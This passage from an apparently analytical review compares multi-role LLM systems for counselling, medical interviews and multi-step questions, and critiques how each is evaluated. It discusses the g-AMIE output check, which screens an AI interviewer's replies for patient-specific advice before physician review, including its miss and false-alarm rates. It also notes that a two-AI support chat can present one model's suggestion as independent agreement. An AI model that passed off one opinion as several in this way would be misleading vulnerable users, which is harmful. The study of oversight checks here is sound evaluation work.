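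## How MAGneT and other counselling systems divide the counsellor's work

STEPPER writes one plan per session, and a single speaker writes each reply. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) also divides the writing of each reply. The system produces synthetic counselling sessions, with language models playing both counsellor and client, so that researchers can train counselling models without using confidential records.

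### One turn through MAGneT

MAGneT divides the counsellor's work among eight roles: a session planner, five writers that each use one technique, a selector that chooses techniques for the current turn, and a final writer. The selector runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the other seven run on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

In one published session, a client named Leonard says his grandfather seems disappointed in him over a mistake he made a few months ago. Mandal and colleagues print only the counsellor's final reply, so the other outputs in the table are invented examples. The middle column follows the published prompts.

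| Role | Text it receives | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Session planner, once per session | Intake form, opening messages, a list of 12 therapy techniques | Find out what Leonard fears would happen, then test it against the evidence |
| Reflection writer | Intake form, conversation | "You seem to carry his disappointment around with you." |
| Questioning writer | Intake form, conversation | "What makes you think he's disappointed?" |
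| Solutions writer | Intake form, conversation | "You could ask him how he feels about it now." |
| Normalising writer | Intake form, conversation | "Many people worry about letting their family down." |
| Education writer | Intake form, conversation | "Guilt can make neutral behaviour look like criticism." |
| Selector | Plan, conversation | Reflection, questioning, education |
| Final writer | The five drafts, the names of the chosen techniques | The reply |

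The published reply combines three techniques: a reflection on the weight of the grandfather's expectations, questions about what exactly would disappoint him and how this affects Leonard's daily life, and an explanation that identifying specific worries can help a person reframe them.

The plan has little influence on the wording. The five writers never receive it, and the final writer receives only the names of the techniques that the selector chose using the plan. If the plan is to test Leonard's fear against the evidence, the final writer is told to ask a question, but not why.

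The final writer doesn't receive the conversation either. In the published reply, the counsellor tells Leonard that his grandfather's expectations are "still a significant burden", although this is only the counsellor's second line and nobody has mentioned expectations yet. A final writer with access to the conversation might have corrected this.

Each reply takes seven model calls, and the plan takes one more per session. An average session takes 15,178 output tokens and 128 seconds, both about 3.6 times the figures for the earlier methods Mandal and colleagues tested. The token count seems to include the client's lines, since the simplest method's 4,067 tokens only slightly exceed the length of a complete session. The ratio for the counsellor alone is therefore probably higher.

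### The comparison with earlier datasets

The two earlier methods are Psych8k and CACTUS. Psych8k generates each reply in a single call, using the conversation and a short instruction to answer as a counsellor. CACTUS uses the same session planner as MAGneT but has one writer, which receives the whole plan. Mandal and colleagues ran all three methods on the same 150 client profiles, each with a positive, neutral and negative attitude to counselling, for 450 planned sessions per method.

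Seven clinical psychologists then compared 50 MAGneT sessions with 50 Psych8k sessions for the same clients, without knowing which was which. Two psychologists judged each pair on nine aspects, including professionalism, safety and supportiveness. On average, they preferred MAGneT in 77.2% of the comparisons.

This clear preference may have causes other than the division of work. MAGneT's writers receive the client's intake form, which describes the problem, its history and the client's family, while Psych8k's counsellor receives only the conversation. MAGneT's writers are also told not to repeat the counsellor's earlier replies exactly, an instruction that neither of the earlier methods includes. In the Psych8k session with Leonard, the counsellor gives the same 90-word reply three times in a row. Adding that instruction to Psych8k's prompt might have reduced the difference.

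GPT-4o also graded the sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which scores six counselling skills from 0 to 6 each. Three are general skills, such as understanding the client, and three are specific to cognitive behavioural therapy, such as choosing a suitable strategy. The paper reports that MAGneT improved on the better of the two earlier methods by 3.2% on the general skills and 4.3% on the specific ones. These are percentages of the full six-point scale, so the average gains were only 0.19 and 0.26 points.

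### Single counsellors and missing roles

In a more telling test, Mandal and colleagues put all of MAGneT's steps into one prompt and ran it on Llama3-8B and the much larger Llama3.3-70B. They also tested MAGneT with roles removed. The table gives each version's average across the six skill ratings, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Counsellor | Average skill rating |
|---|---|
| Single 70B model, all steps in one prompt | 4.51 |
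| MAGneT | 3.75 |
| MAGneT without the session planner | 3.67 |
| MAGneT with an 8B selector | 3.57 |
| MAGneT with an 8B selector and without the five writers | 3.53 |
| Psych8k | 3.48 |
| MAGneT without the selector | 3.47 |
| CACTUS | 3.47 |
| MAGneT without the planner and selector | 3.41 |
| Single 8B model, all steps in one prompt | 3.27 |

Mandal and colleagues conclude that dividing the work improves a small model's performance but doesn't make it as good as a much larger one. The evidence for the second claim is strong. The single 70B model beat MAGneT on all six skills, by an average of 0.76 points, which is more than the gap between MAGneT and the single 8B model. It also wrote about a quarter as many tokens per session and took 36 seconds instead of 128. However, it ran on four 48 GB graphics processors, while MAGneT's 8B model needs only one with 32 GB, so MAGneT may still suit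 someone who can't run a larger model.

The first half of the conclusion depends on how well the single 8B model could have done, and its prompt put it at a disadvantage. The prompt requires the model to make a plan, write five drafts and choose techniques "internally", then output only two to four sentences. Llama3-8B can only write drafts in its output, so it couldn't carry out these steps as described. This setup scored 0.21 points lower than Psych8k, which uses the same model with a far simpler prompt. A fairer test would let the single model write out its plan and drafts, then remove them before the client reads the reply.

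The other rows also suggest that most of MAGneT's advantage doesn't come from the five specialised writers. MAGneT scored 0.48 points higher than the single 8B model. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama3-8B as the selector removes 0.18 of those points. Removing the five writers from that version, so that the final writer applies the chosen techniques directly, lowers the score by only another 0.04. The remaining 0.26 may come from planning and selecting techniques in separate calls, or from differences between the prompts.

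The selector seems to matter more. Without it, MAGneT still has a session plan and five drafts but scores no higher than Psych8k. This ablation isn't clean, because Mandal and colleagues also gave the final writer the plan and the conversation when they removed the selector. Still, the extra information should have helped, so the drop is some evidence that choosing a technique before writing is useful.

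At least one writer was almost redundant. The solutions writer produced a draft every turn, but when Llama3-8B was the selector, it chose "providing solutions" only 15 times in about 22,000 selections. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the selector's prompt, which groups solutions with education, so the selector may have labelled most advice as education.

The advantage also depends on the backbone model. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama3-8B, CACTUS averaged 4.44 and MAGneT 4.26, with CACTUS ahead on four of the six skills. Mandal and colleagues explain that Llama's plans name each technique, which helps the selector, while Qwen's plans blend several techniques into broader goals. The selector may then respond to one visible cue and miss the plan's overall intention.

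The MAGneT paper describes this as a mismatch between the selector and Qwen's style of planning, not a limitation of dividing the work. But the mismatch arises only because MAGneT has a separate role that interprets the plan and reduces it to a few labels. CACTUS avoids the problem by giving its writer the whole plan.

### Moving the steps into one trained model

MAGneT is designed to produce training data, so its extra model calls matter less if another model can learn from its sessions. Mandal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on sessions from 90 clients and tested it on 50 others. The fine-tuned model answers in one call, without planners or drafts, and its skill ratings averaged 3.70, close to MAGneT's 3.75. Llama3-8B fine-tuned on Psych8k sessions instead averaged 3.28.

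This resembles the result for ToMAgent, where training on selected utterances provided much of the benefit of writing down mental states. Dividing the counsellor's work may be more useful for producing good training examples than for answering each message. But the two MAGneT figures come from different sets of clients, so they don't establish that the trained model fully matches the system.

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FiSMiness*, keep the steps when the system replies but train one model to carry out all of them. They use an 8B Llama model and ESConv, a dataset of about 1,300 emotional support conversations between people, with labels for the emotions of the person seeking help and the supporter's strategies. The trained model makes three calls per turn:

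1. It infers the person's emotion from the conversation.
2. It chooses one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or providing suggestions.
3. It writes the reply, with the emotion and strategy in the prompt.

For instance, in one ESConv conversation, someone hates their job but is scared to leave it. One turn has the emotion label "anxiety" and the strategy label "reflection of feelings", and the supporter replies that they feel the person's pain.

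The roles are still divided, but they share one set of trained parameters. Zhao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the three steps, and a version that goes through the steps in a single running dialogue. The comparison model chooses a strategy and writes the reply in one call. Human ratings range from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the results of GPT-4o's comparisons with the one-call model.

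| Version, all 8B | Satisfaction, human raters | Wins and losses, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to choose and reply in one call | 2.9 | |
| Three separately trained models | 3.5 | 51.8% and 41.8% |
| One model, one running dialogue | 3.7 | 59.5% and 29.4% |
| One model, separate prompts | 3.9 | 53.5% and 39.2% |

In this test, the human raters preferred both versions with one shared model to the version with a separate model for each of the three roles. Zhao and colleagues think that learning all three tasks together helps the model, which is plausible because recognising an emotion and answering it require similar knowledge.

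The steps do seem to help, since satisfaction rose from 2.9 with the one-call model to 3.9 with FiSMiness. The improvement probably doesn't come from matching people's choice of strategy more often, because the one-call model scored 23.2 and FiSMiness 23.7 on agreement with the strategies human supporters chose. However, FiSMiness did spread its replies more evenly across strategies.

The reply doesn't always follow the chosen strategy either. In one printed conversation, someone says they have cut down on drinking to save their marriage. FiSMiness chooses "reflection of feelings", then writes "I appreciate your efforts. You should keep trying." This is encouragement, which is a separate strategy among the eight. The human supporter's reply in the dataset is also labelled "reflection of feelings" and is also mostly praise, so the model may have learned the mismatch from its training data.

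The human ratings need some caution because the raters were the researchers' own interns. They rated FiSMiness higher than GPT-4o (3.5) and the original human replies (3.3). They rated individual replies, so their ratings provide little evidence about whether a person would feel better after a whole conversation.

### What judge models miss in counselling

Human raters gave the version of FiSMiness with separate prompts the highest score for satisfaction, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, most often preferred the version with a running dialogue. Zhao and colleagues would have picked a different design if they had relied on GPT-4o alone.

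The judge's instructions may explain part of this. GPT-4o was told to decide mainly by how closely a reply follows the "provided strategy", but the published prompt has no separate slot for the strategy. Unless the conversation history included it, GPT-4o had to guess which strategy each reply was supposed to follow. The human raters also scored agreement with the strategy, and on that measure too they ranked the version with separate prompts first, at 4.1 against 3.7 for the running dialogue.

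The size of a measured improvement can also depend on which model scores the replies. When Mandal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, MAGneT still had the highest average skill rating, but its lead over Psych8k fell from 0.27 points to 0.10. The gain on therapy-specific skills fell from 4.3% of the scale to about 0.2%, with Qwen rating all three methods close to 4 on each of these skills.

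Mandal and colleagues infer that Qwen is a less critical judge, and GPT-4o may well be better at telling good sessions from mediocre ones. But Qwen's ratings show no difference in therapy-specific skills, so they can't confirm one. The psychologists' preference is therefore better evidence for MAGneT than the skill ratings, despite the differences between the prompts.

Estimating how a client feels is harder. GPT-4o rated each simulated client's emotions before and after the session on a scale from 1 to 5. Among clients with a negative attitude to counselling, positive emotions fell by 0.15 points in MAGneT's sessions and by 0.01 in Psych8k's. Psychologists nevertheless preferred MAGneT's sessions with these clients in 76% to 91% of 34 comparisons, depending on the aspect they judged.

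Mandal and colleagues suggest that good counselling leads reluctant clients to express more negative feelings, and that the judge, GPT-4o, mistakes these for harm. This could be right, but the psychologists compared the quality of the sessions and didn't rate how the clients felt afterwards. A skilful session can still leave someone feeling worse, at least for a while. The clients were also language models instructed to be resistant, so neither measure can show how a real person would have felt.

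*A Safety-Aware Role-Orchestrated Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Behavioral Health Communication Simulation* (Cho, 2026) has a more serious problem with weak measurement. Its system has six roles. Four handle empathy, motivation, planning and questioning negative thoughts, and a controller decides which of these to use for each message. A "Director" combines their outputs into one reply, and a "Responsible Agent" checks the reply for safety.

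Cho ran the system on transcripts from seven people, taken from a collection of 189 interviews about psychological distress. GPT-4-turbo, one of the two models that ran the system, graded 50 of the outputs from 1 to 5, and no people rated them.

| Role | Empathy | Helpfulness | Coherence | Appropriateness | Fit with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.80 | 3.80 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Motivation | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
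| Planning | 3.60 | 3.80 | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.60 |
| Questioning negative thoughts | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Director | 4.00 | 4.11 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Responsible Agent | 3.86 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

Every role has a perfect score for coherence, so this measure can't distinguish a good role from a bad one or show whether the roles work well together. It would be surprising if all the outputs really were perfectly coherent, because Cho removed the interviewer's questions from the transcripts and gave the system only the answers. Cho also removed remarks of fewer than three words, which would have excluded replies such as "not really", even when they were revealing.

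The people in the transcripts had been answering the original interviewer years earlier, so their next message was the same whatever the system wrote. A clumsy reply couldn't affect what the person said next, and the test couldn't measure whether the system makes people more or less willing to talk.

The results are evidence that the empathy role sounds more empathetic than the planning role, which is how the two were prompted. The abstract mentions a comparison with a single-agent baseline, but the results section gives no figures for it, so the results provide no evidence that six roles write better replies than one.

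The safety results are also less reassuring than they appear, because the published percentages imply that GPT-3.5-turbo labelled one of the same 50 outputs "inappropriate". It sorted the outputs into twelve categories, and Cho counts the appearance of all twelve as a sign of full coverage. Seven categories account for 45 outputs, so the other five, including "inappropriate", must contain one each.

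Cho doesn't say which role produced it or whether the Responsible Agent caught it. A test of the safety check would need to report how often the check changed a reply and how many harmful replies got through. The 50 outputs include too few harmful examples to measure this reliably, so the test would also need more of them, perhaps written deliberately.

### One visible AI or two

People who use a system like MAGneT or FiSMiness would see one reply and could not tell how many roles contributed to it. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Dyads to Groups*, instead tested a group chat in which a person talks to several AIs. They expected this to make people feel more connected to the source of support, as support groups can, because several participants appear to be listening and responding to each other.

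In the first experiment, 150 people recruited online each described an upsetting conflict with a friend or relative and a worry about work, money or health. They discussed each problem for at least five rounds with either one AI or two, both using GPT-4o. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how much the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings.

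Among the 140 people included in the analysis, the average rating was 5.39 with two AIs and 4.83 with one (p = 0.006). The 0.56-point difference is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The analysis treats two conversations by the same person as independent, which makes the p-value too low, but the result would probably still be significant if this were corrected.

People also felt more connected to the AIs in the group chat, and in a statistical model this feeling accounted for about 0.35 of the 0.56 points. Ratings of trustworthiness didn't differ significantly. Of the four studies, only this one had the people receiving support rate it themselves, so it measures their own experience, which simulated clients and outside raters can't report.

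However, one model call wrote both voices' messages, which the chat displayed under two names, whereas MAGneT's writers are separate roles. The pair could also write up to 600 characters per turn, while the single AI was limited to 300, and the extra text might explain some or all of the difference. A single AI with a limit of 600 characters would have been a useful control.

Later experiments give further reason for caution, although they only compared different groups of people. The second analysed 137 people and found no significant difference in average ratings, which were 4.91 with two AIs, 5.33 with three and 4.92 with four (p = 0.15). The third included 215 people and varied what each of two AIs offered.

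| Two AIs offering | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No assigned kinds of support | 4.82 |
| Emotional support first, information second | 5.01 |
| Information first, emotional support second | 4.90 |
| Emotional support from both | 4.59 |
| Information from both | 4.30 |

Hu and colleagues say these results support their hypothesis that the mix of roles matters, but the overall difference isn't significant by the usual standard (p = 0.087). The two mixed groups also scored only 0.08 and 0.19 points higher than the AIs without assigned roles. The larger differences came from restricting both AIs to the same kind of support, which prevented them from offering other kinds the person might have needed.

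The other two experiments reused the two-AI chat from the first, with the same prompt, and its ratings were 4.91 and 4.82. These are about the same as the single AI's 4.83 in the first experiment. The participants were different, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that the two-AI chat's original 5.39 may have been unusually high. Repeating the comparison between one AI and two would be the best way to find out.

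In a pilot study with 74 people in the analysis, ratings tended in the opposite direction. The pilot used an online forum instead of a chat, and four AIs with different invented backgrounds. People rated the group 4.99 and the single AI 5.44 (p = 0.061). The four AIs' replies came from separate model calls, so the design that actually divided the work more got lower ratings. But the forum layout and the number of AIs also changed, and either could explain the result.

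Hidden roles can help a person only by changing the reply, but visible voices can affect the person even if the advice is no better, because agreement between two participants may feel supportive. Hu and colleagues note that people find a group's views harder to dismiss than an individual's and may feel drawn to adopt them. In human groups, agreement can be a reason for confidence because each person has reached their own judgement. In the group chat, both sides of the agreement came from a single model call, so someone deciding whether to confront a relative could mistake one suggestion for two independent opinions.

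## How guardrailed AMIE checks a medical interview against rules

A safety check like Cho's Responsible Agent is hard to evaluate, partly because a reply can be unsafe in so many ways. Google's guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which interviews patients by text chat before a physician reviews their case, has a much narrower check. It screens each reply only for medical advice specific to that patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* that they designed g-AMIE to leave diagnosing and treating individual patients to a physician because these are regulated activities.

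Under the rule, g-AMIE may not give a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or recommend anything tailored to the patient, including treatments, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. The rule does not cover general medical information.

### The interviewer, the check and the note writer

All three roles run on one backbone model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Role | Text it receives | Text it passes on |
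|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | The conversation, a running summary, instructions for the current phase | A draft reply to the patient |
| Check | The draft reply, the definition of advice, examples | The same reply or a rewritten one |
| Note writer, after the interview | The full conversation | A clinical note and a draft message to the patient |

The interviewer works in three phases. It first takes a general history. It then lists possible diagnoses, updating the list every turn, and asks questions that help decide between them. Finally, it summarises what the patient has told it and invites corrections and questions.

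In the second phase, the interviewer's prompt contains a list of likely diagnoses and an instruction not to reveal them. Vedadi and colleagues didn't want to rely on that instruction alone, because worried patients ask what is wrong with them and a model trained to be helpful may answer. The check screens every reply and rewrites any that contain advice. It makes at most three attempts per turn because the patient is waiting. The published description doesn't cover what happens if the third attempt still contains advice.

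The note writer has no such restriction. It writes up the patient's account and any measurements, uses them to propose diagnoses and a plan, and then drafts a message that explains both to the patient. A physician can edit all of this before approving the message, or ask for another consultation instead.

### A question about cancer

In one published conversation, an actor plays Amy, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain who has lost two or three kilograms. Near the end, she asks whether it could be something serious like cancer. Vedadi and colleagues published only the replies Amy received, not the drafts behind them, so the first draft here is invented.

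1. The interviewer drafts "Cancer is less likely than an ulcer, but with your weight loss you should have an endoscopy."
2. The check compares the draft with the definition. It ranks two diagnoses using Amy's symptoms and recommends a test, so it breaks both parts of the rule.
3. The check rewrites the draft. Amy reads that her worry is natural, that g-AMIE can't discuss specific possibilities, and that a doctor will review her case and email her.
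4. The note writer lists an ulcer as the most likely diagnosis and stomach cancer as a less likely one, and recommends an urgent endoscopy. The draft message tells Amy the same.
5. The physician edits the message and approves it.

Amy gets an answer to her question only after a physician has reviewed it. This makes it easier to keep the check strict, because blocking an answer usually only delays it, whereas an ordinary chatbot has nobody to pass the question to.

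### The simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The 20 clinicians in each human group had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note. The actors had instructions to ask about diagnoses, so all three groups faced some pressure to break the rule.

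Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and 19 others rated the results. The table gives percentages. A Gemini model judged whether the diagnosis was correct, and people made the other assessments.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that kept to the rule | 90.0 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
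| Conversations that definitely contained advice | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2 | 51.7 | 40.0 |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Record sufficient for later care | 80.0 | 75.0 | 53.3 |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 |

g-AMIE kept to the rule in 54 of its 60 conversations. With so few conversations, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. The other six were unclear or probable violations, and only one person rated each conversation. One borderline reply told a patient that "a more detailed log" of their blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be either a request for information or a recommendation.

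The physicians' lower rate doesn't mean they gave worse care. One broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test because her medication dose might need adjusting, advice that would be normal in an ordinary consultation. Vedadi and colleagues point out that physicians are used to giving advice and had no training in withholding it. None of the clinicians had their messages checked and rewritten, yet the nurse practitioners and physician assistants followed the rule about as well as g-AMIE did.

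The check is also unlikely to explain why g-AMIE conducted better interviews, because its purpose is to remove advice. g-AMIE probably covered more warning signs because of the interviewer's instructions or the backbone model.

### What the reviewing physicians changed

The reviewing physicians, who were the final check, saw a clinically important reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed across all three groups. They consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes (12.5%) as in those by physicians (21%) and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants (14.3%). In one note, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and cited its supposed absence as evidence against gallbladder inflammation. The automated check wouldn't catch this kind of mistake because it only screens replies for advice.

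However, the edits didn't reliably improve the results. Independent raters found that the edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of cases and better in only 6.7%, and judged that the message still lacked the right edits in 43.3% of cases. The reviewers who made the edits had no special training for this task, and the ratings may undervalue the safety warnings they added.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study of AMIE. Other differences between the two studies could have affected this comparison. In the new trial, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

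### How accurate the check is on its own

Vedadi and colleagues didn't test g-AMIE without the check or report how often the check rewrote a draft. The interviewer was already instructed to avoid giving advice, so it might have followed the rule almost as often without the check. The trial is evidence that the whole system can follow the rule, but not that it needs a separate role to do so. Newer models may also follow the instruction more reliably than Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

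The researchers tested whether Gemini 2.0 Flash could recognise advice. Three medical students labelled the 1,309 turns in 100 conversations from an earlier version of AMIE that was free to give advice. The researchers took the average rating of the two students who agreed most often as the correct answer. Given 11 of these turns as examples in its prompt, the model classified 95.96% of the remaining turns correctly.

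That is about one error in 25 turns, or one every two conversations. But the figure combines missed advice with wrongly flagged replies, which have very different consequences. Suppose 10% of 1,300 turns contained advice and the check made 52 errors.

| | If every error is a miss | If every error is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with advice that the check catches | 78 of 130 | 130 of 130 |
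| Harmless turns that it flags | 0 of 1,170 | 52 of 1,170 |

The first check would let 40% of the advice through, and the second would catch all of it but also flag some harmless replies. Both would be 96% accurate, while a check that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

The reported accuracy may also overstate how well the check works on g-AMIE's own conversations. Vedadi and colleagues tuned the prompt on the same conversations they used to measure accuracy, and the students labeled conversations from a version of AMIE that could name a diagnosis outright. An interviewer told to avoid advice is more likely to produce borderline drafts, which are harder to classify.

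### Why a narrow rule is easier to check

A critic with a narrow rule is easier to test because people can label examples and measure its mistakes. But the three students agreed on only 80% of turns, because whether something counts as advice can depend on the context. They would probably agree less often on whether a reply was "appropriate". In SOTOPIA, for example, GPT-4 and human raters often disagreed about social rules.

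A narrow rule also requires less judgement from the critic. The critic can often tell whether a draft breaks the rule from its text alone, because a named diagnosis or a recommended test would appear there. The check applies to the reply, whereas MetaMind's norm step rewrites the system's guess about what the person means.

Many medical risks don't fit a rule like this. When patients leave out important details, for example, models tend to give agreeable, reassuring answers instead of asking for the missing information. *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots* introduces CareGuardAI, a multi-role system that addresses this broader problem. To catch it, a critic has to work out what the patient hasn't mentioned and whether it matters. That takes medical judgement, so a critic that shares the responder's backbone model may miss what the responder missed.

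A reply can obey a narrow rule and still be poor. g-AMIE's interviews missed over a third of the listed warning signs. Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask about all of them. But a check for advice wouldn't detect a missing question even if it were essential.

### When blocking a reply does harm

In the conversation about stomach pain, Amy also mentions that her vomit looked like it had coffee grounds in it, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding. g-AMIE replies that this could be significant, adds it to her information and asks whether she has other questions. It doesn't tell her when to seek urgent help. The reviewing physician later adds a warning to the message, telling her to go to hospital if the vomiting returns before her appointment, especially if there is blood.

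It isn't clear whether the check removed such a warning or the interviewer never wrote one. Either way, telling Amy to go to hospital because of her symptoms would count as advice under the rule. Physicians review cases after the interview, possibly much later, so a patient who is bleeding could lose valuable time. One solution would be to let the interviewer give a standard warning about vomiting blood, which would fit the existing definition because a warning that applies to everyone isn't tailored to Amy.

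Blocking can also withhold an explanation that a patient needs. Another character had received a laboratory report after a miscarriage and didn't understand the term "complete mole". The clinician explained that it is an abnormal pregnancy that can't produce a viable fetus and is sometimes associated with cancer, so she needed follow-up care. A strict check might have blocked this reply because it concerned her own test result, even though the clinician was mostly explaining a diagnosis she already had.

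How strict the check should be depends on what happens after it blocks a message. Cicero's check on intent also seems to have blocked many harmless messages, but a lost message in a board game rarely matters much. In g-AMIE, a false alarm is acceptable if a physician will answer within minutes and the problem isn't urgent. The trial measured how often g-AMIE gave advice it should have withheld, but not how often it withheld information it could safely have given, so a system could score well by refusing to answer any medical question.

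### A study with real patients

A later study tested AMIE in a real clinic, but without g-AMIE's rule. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version used newer Gemini models and told patients about possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer to discuss them with their doctor. The description of the system doesn't mention a separate checking role.

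A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress about the conversation, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. The physicians never stopped a conversation, but they spoke up three times. They asked one patient about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version published in The Lancet, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

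Among the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, but its first suggestion was right in only 56%. Under g-AMIE's rule, patients would not have seen any of these suggestions, right or wrong, until a physician had reviewed them. Even without this rule, AMIE was instructed to leave treatment decisions to the doctor, and patients rated it lower on involving them in those decisions and providing a suitable treatment plan.

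Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE became more confident during a conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was correct. g-AMIE's interviewer stops investigating when its confidence is high or it reaches a turn limit, so it might stop too soon if it is confident but mistaken. A check for advice would not catch this.

The study had no comparison group, and patients knew a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Clinic staff had excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and AMIE didn't send any participants to hospital. The study therefore couldn't test how AMIE would respond to a real patient who, like Amy, mentions a possible emergency near the end of the conversation.

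## One model against several roles with the same amount of reasoning

Vedadi and colleagues didn't test g-AMIE without its check, and Zhang and colleagues didn't give the systems they compared with MetaMind as much computation as MetaMind used. Nearly all stricter comparisons use tasks other than conversation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one model with five multi-role designs on factual questions. Every design had the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model generates while reasoning, not counting its prompt or final answer.

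The questions take several steps to answer. An invented example is "When did the country where the inventor of dynamite was born join the European Union?", which requires identifying Alfred Nobel, then Sweden, then 1995. The researchers used a question set called FRAMES and the four-step questions from another set called MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model graded its own answers by comparing them with the known correct ones.

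### The five designs

The single model gets the whole budget in one call, with an instruction to think step by step. The other designs divide the budget among several calls:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a worker handles each step using the results so far, and an aggregator returns the final answer.
- **Subtasks:** a planner writes independent subtasks, workers complete them in parallel, and an aggregator combines the results.
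- **Parallel roles:** four workers with different jobs receive the whole question, and an aggregator combines their outputs.
- **Debate:** two debaters answer, each criticises the other's answer, and a judge picks the final one.
- **Ensemble:** several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the parallel-roles design, two solvers each try to answer the question. A fact extractor lists the people, places and conditions in the question, and a skeptic looks for pitfalls and other interpretations. For the question about dynamite, the skeptic might warn that Nobel lived in several countries and that only his birthplace counts. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, each of the four workers gets 250.

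The skeptic works at the same time as the solvers, so it can't criticise their answers. Debate is the only design with critics that receive an answer. The sequential design is the closest to a planner followed by a responder.

### Accuracy at each budget

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. The "longer prompt" tells the single model to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before it answers.

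| Budget in thinking tokens | One model | One model, longer prompt | Sequential | Subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
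| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Parallel roles beat the single model by 7.3 points at 100 tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single model had the highest average, but its lead over parallel roles shrank from 3.7 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. "Outperform" in the paper's title is therefore a little strong. With enough tokens, most designs were about as accurate as the single model, and only the two that start with a planner were still clearly less accurate.

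The advantage at 100 tokens comes largely from reasoning that the budget does not account for. Gemini's budget is a guide, so the model can exceed it. On FRAMES with a budget of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 620 visible words of reasoning with parallel roles and about 140 as a single model. The two Gemini models account for over four fifths of the advantage at this budget, and with the other two models it was only about 2.5 points. Some of that may also come from uncounted reasoning, because the workers are prompted to give an "analysis" along with an answer, while the single model has to return only the answer.

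At high budgets, the single model and the roles have the same token limit but use different amounts. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, Qwen used about 1,300 as a single model and reached 26.3% accuracy, while with parallel roles it used about 4,850 and reached 27.1%. When the roles used about 1,900 tokens, they scored 25.6%. The single model therefore got nearly the same accuracy with far fewer tokens, though the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done if it had used the rest.

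The strongest evidence for dividing the work comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 47.0% at a budget of 5,000 tokens and the single model scored 41.9%. With the longer prompt, the single model scored 45.5% and used about half as many reported tokens as debate, so better instructions closed most of the gap.

Debate might do even better with a different prompt. The published template for its critics includes the other debater's answer but not the question. Unless the program adds the question elsewhere, a critic would receive an answer such as "1995" without the question it answers.

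### How correct answers got lost

Tran and Kiela also looked at the questions on which the single model and the sequential design disagreed. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of 1,175 questions correctly only as a single model and 72 only with the sequential design. For Qwen, the numbers were 96 and 60. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

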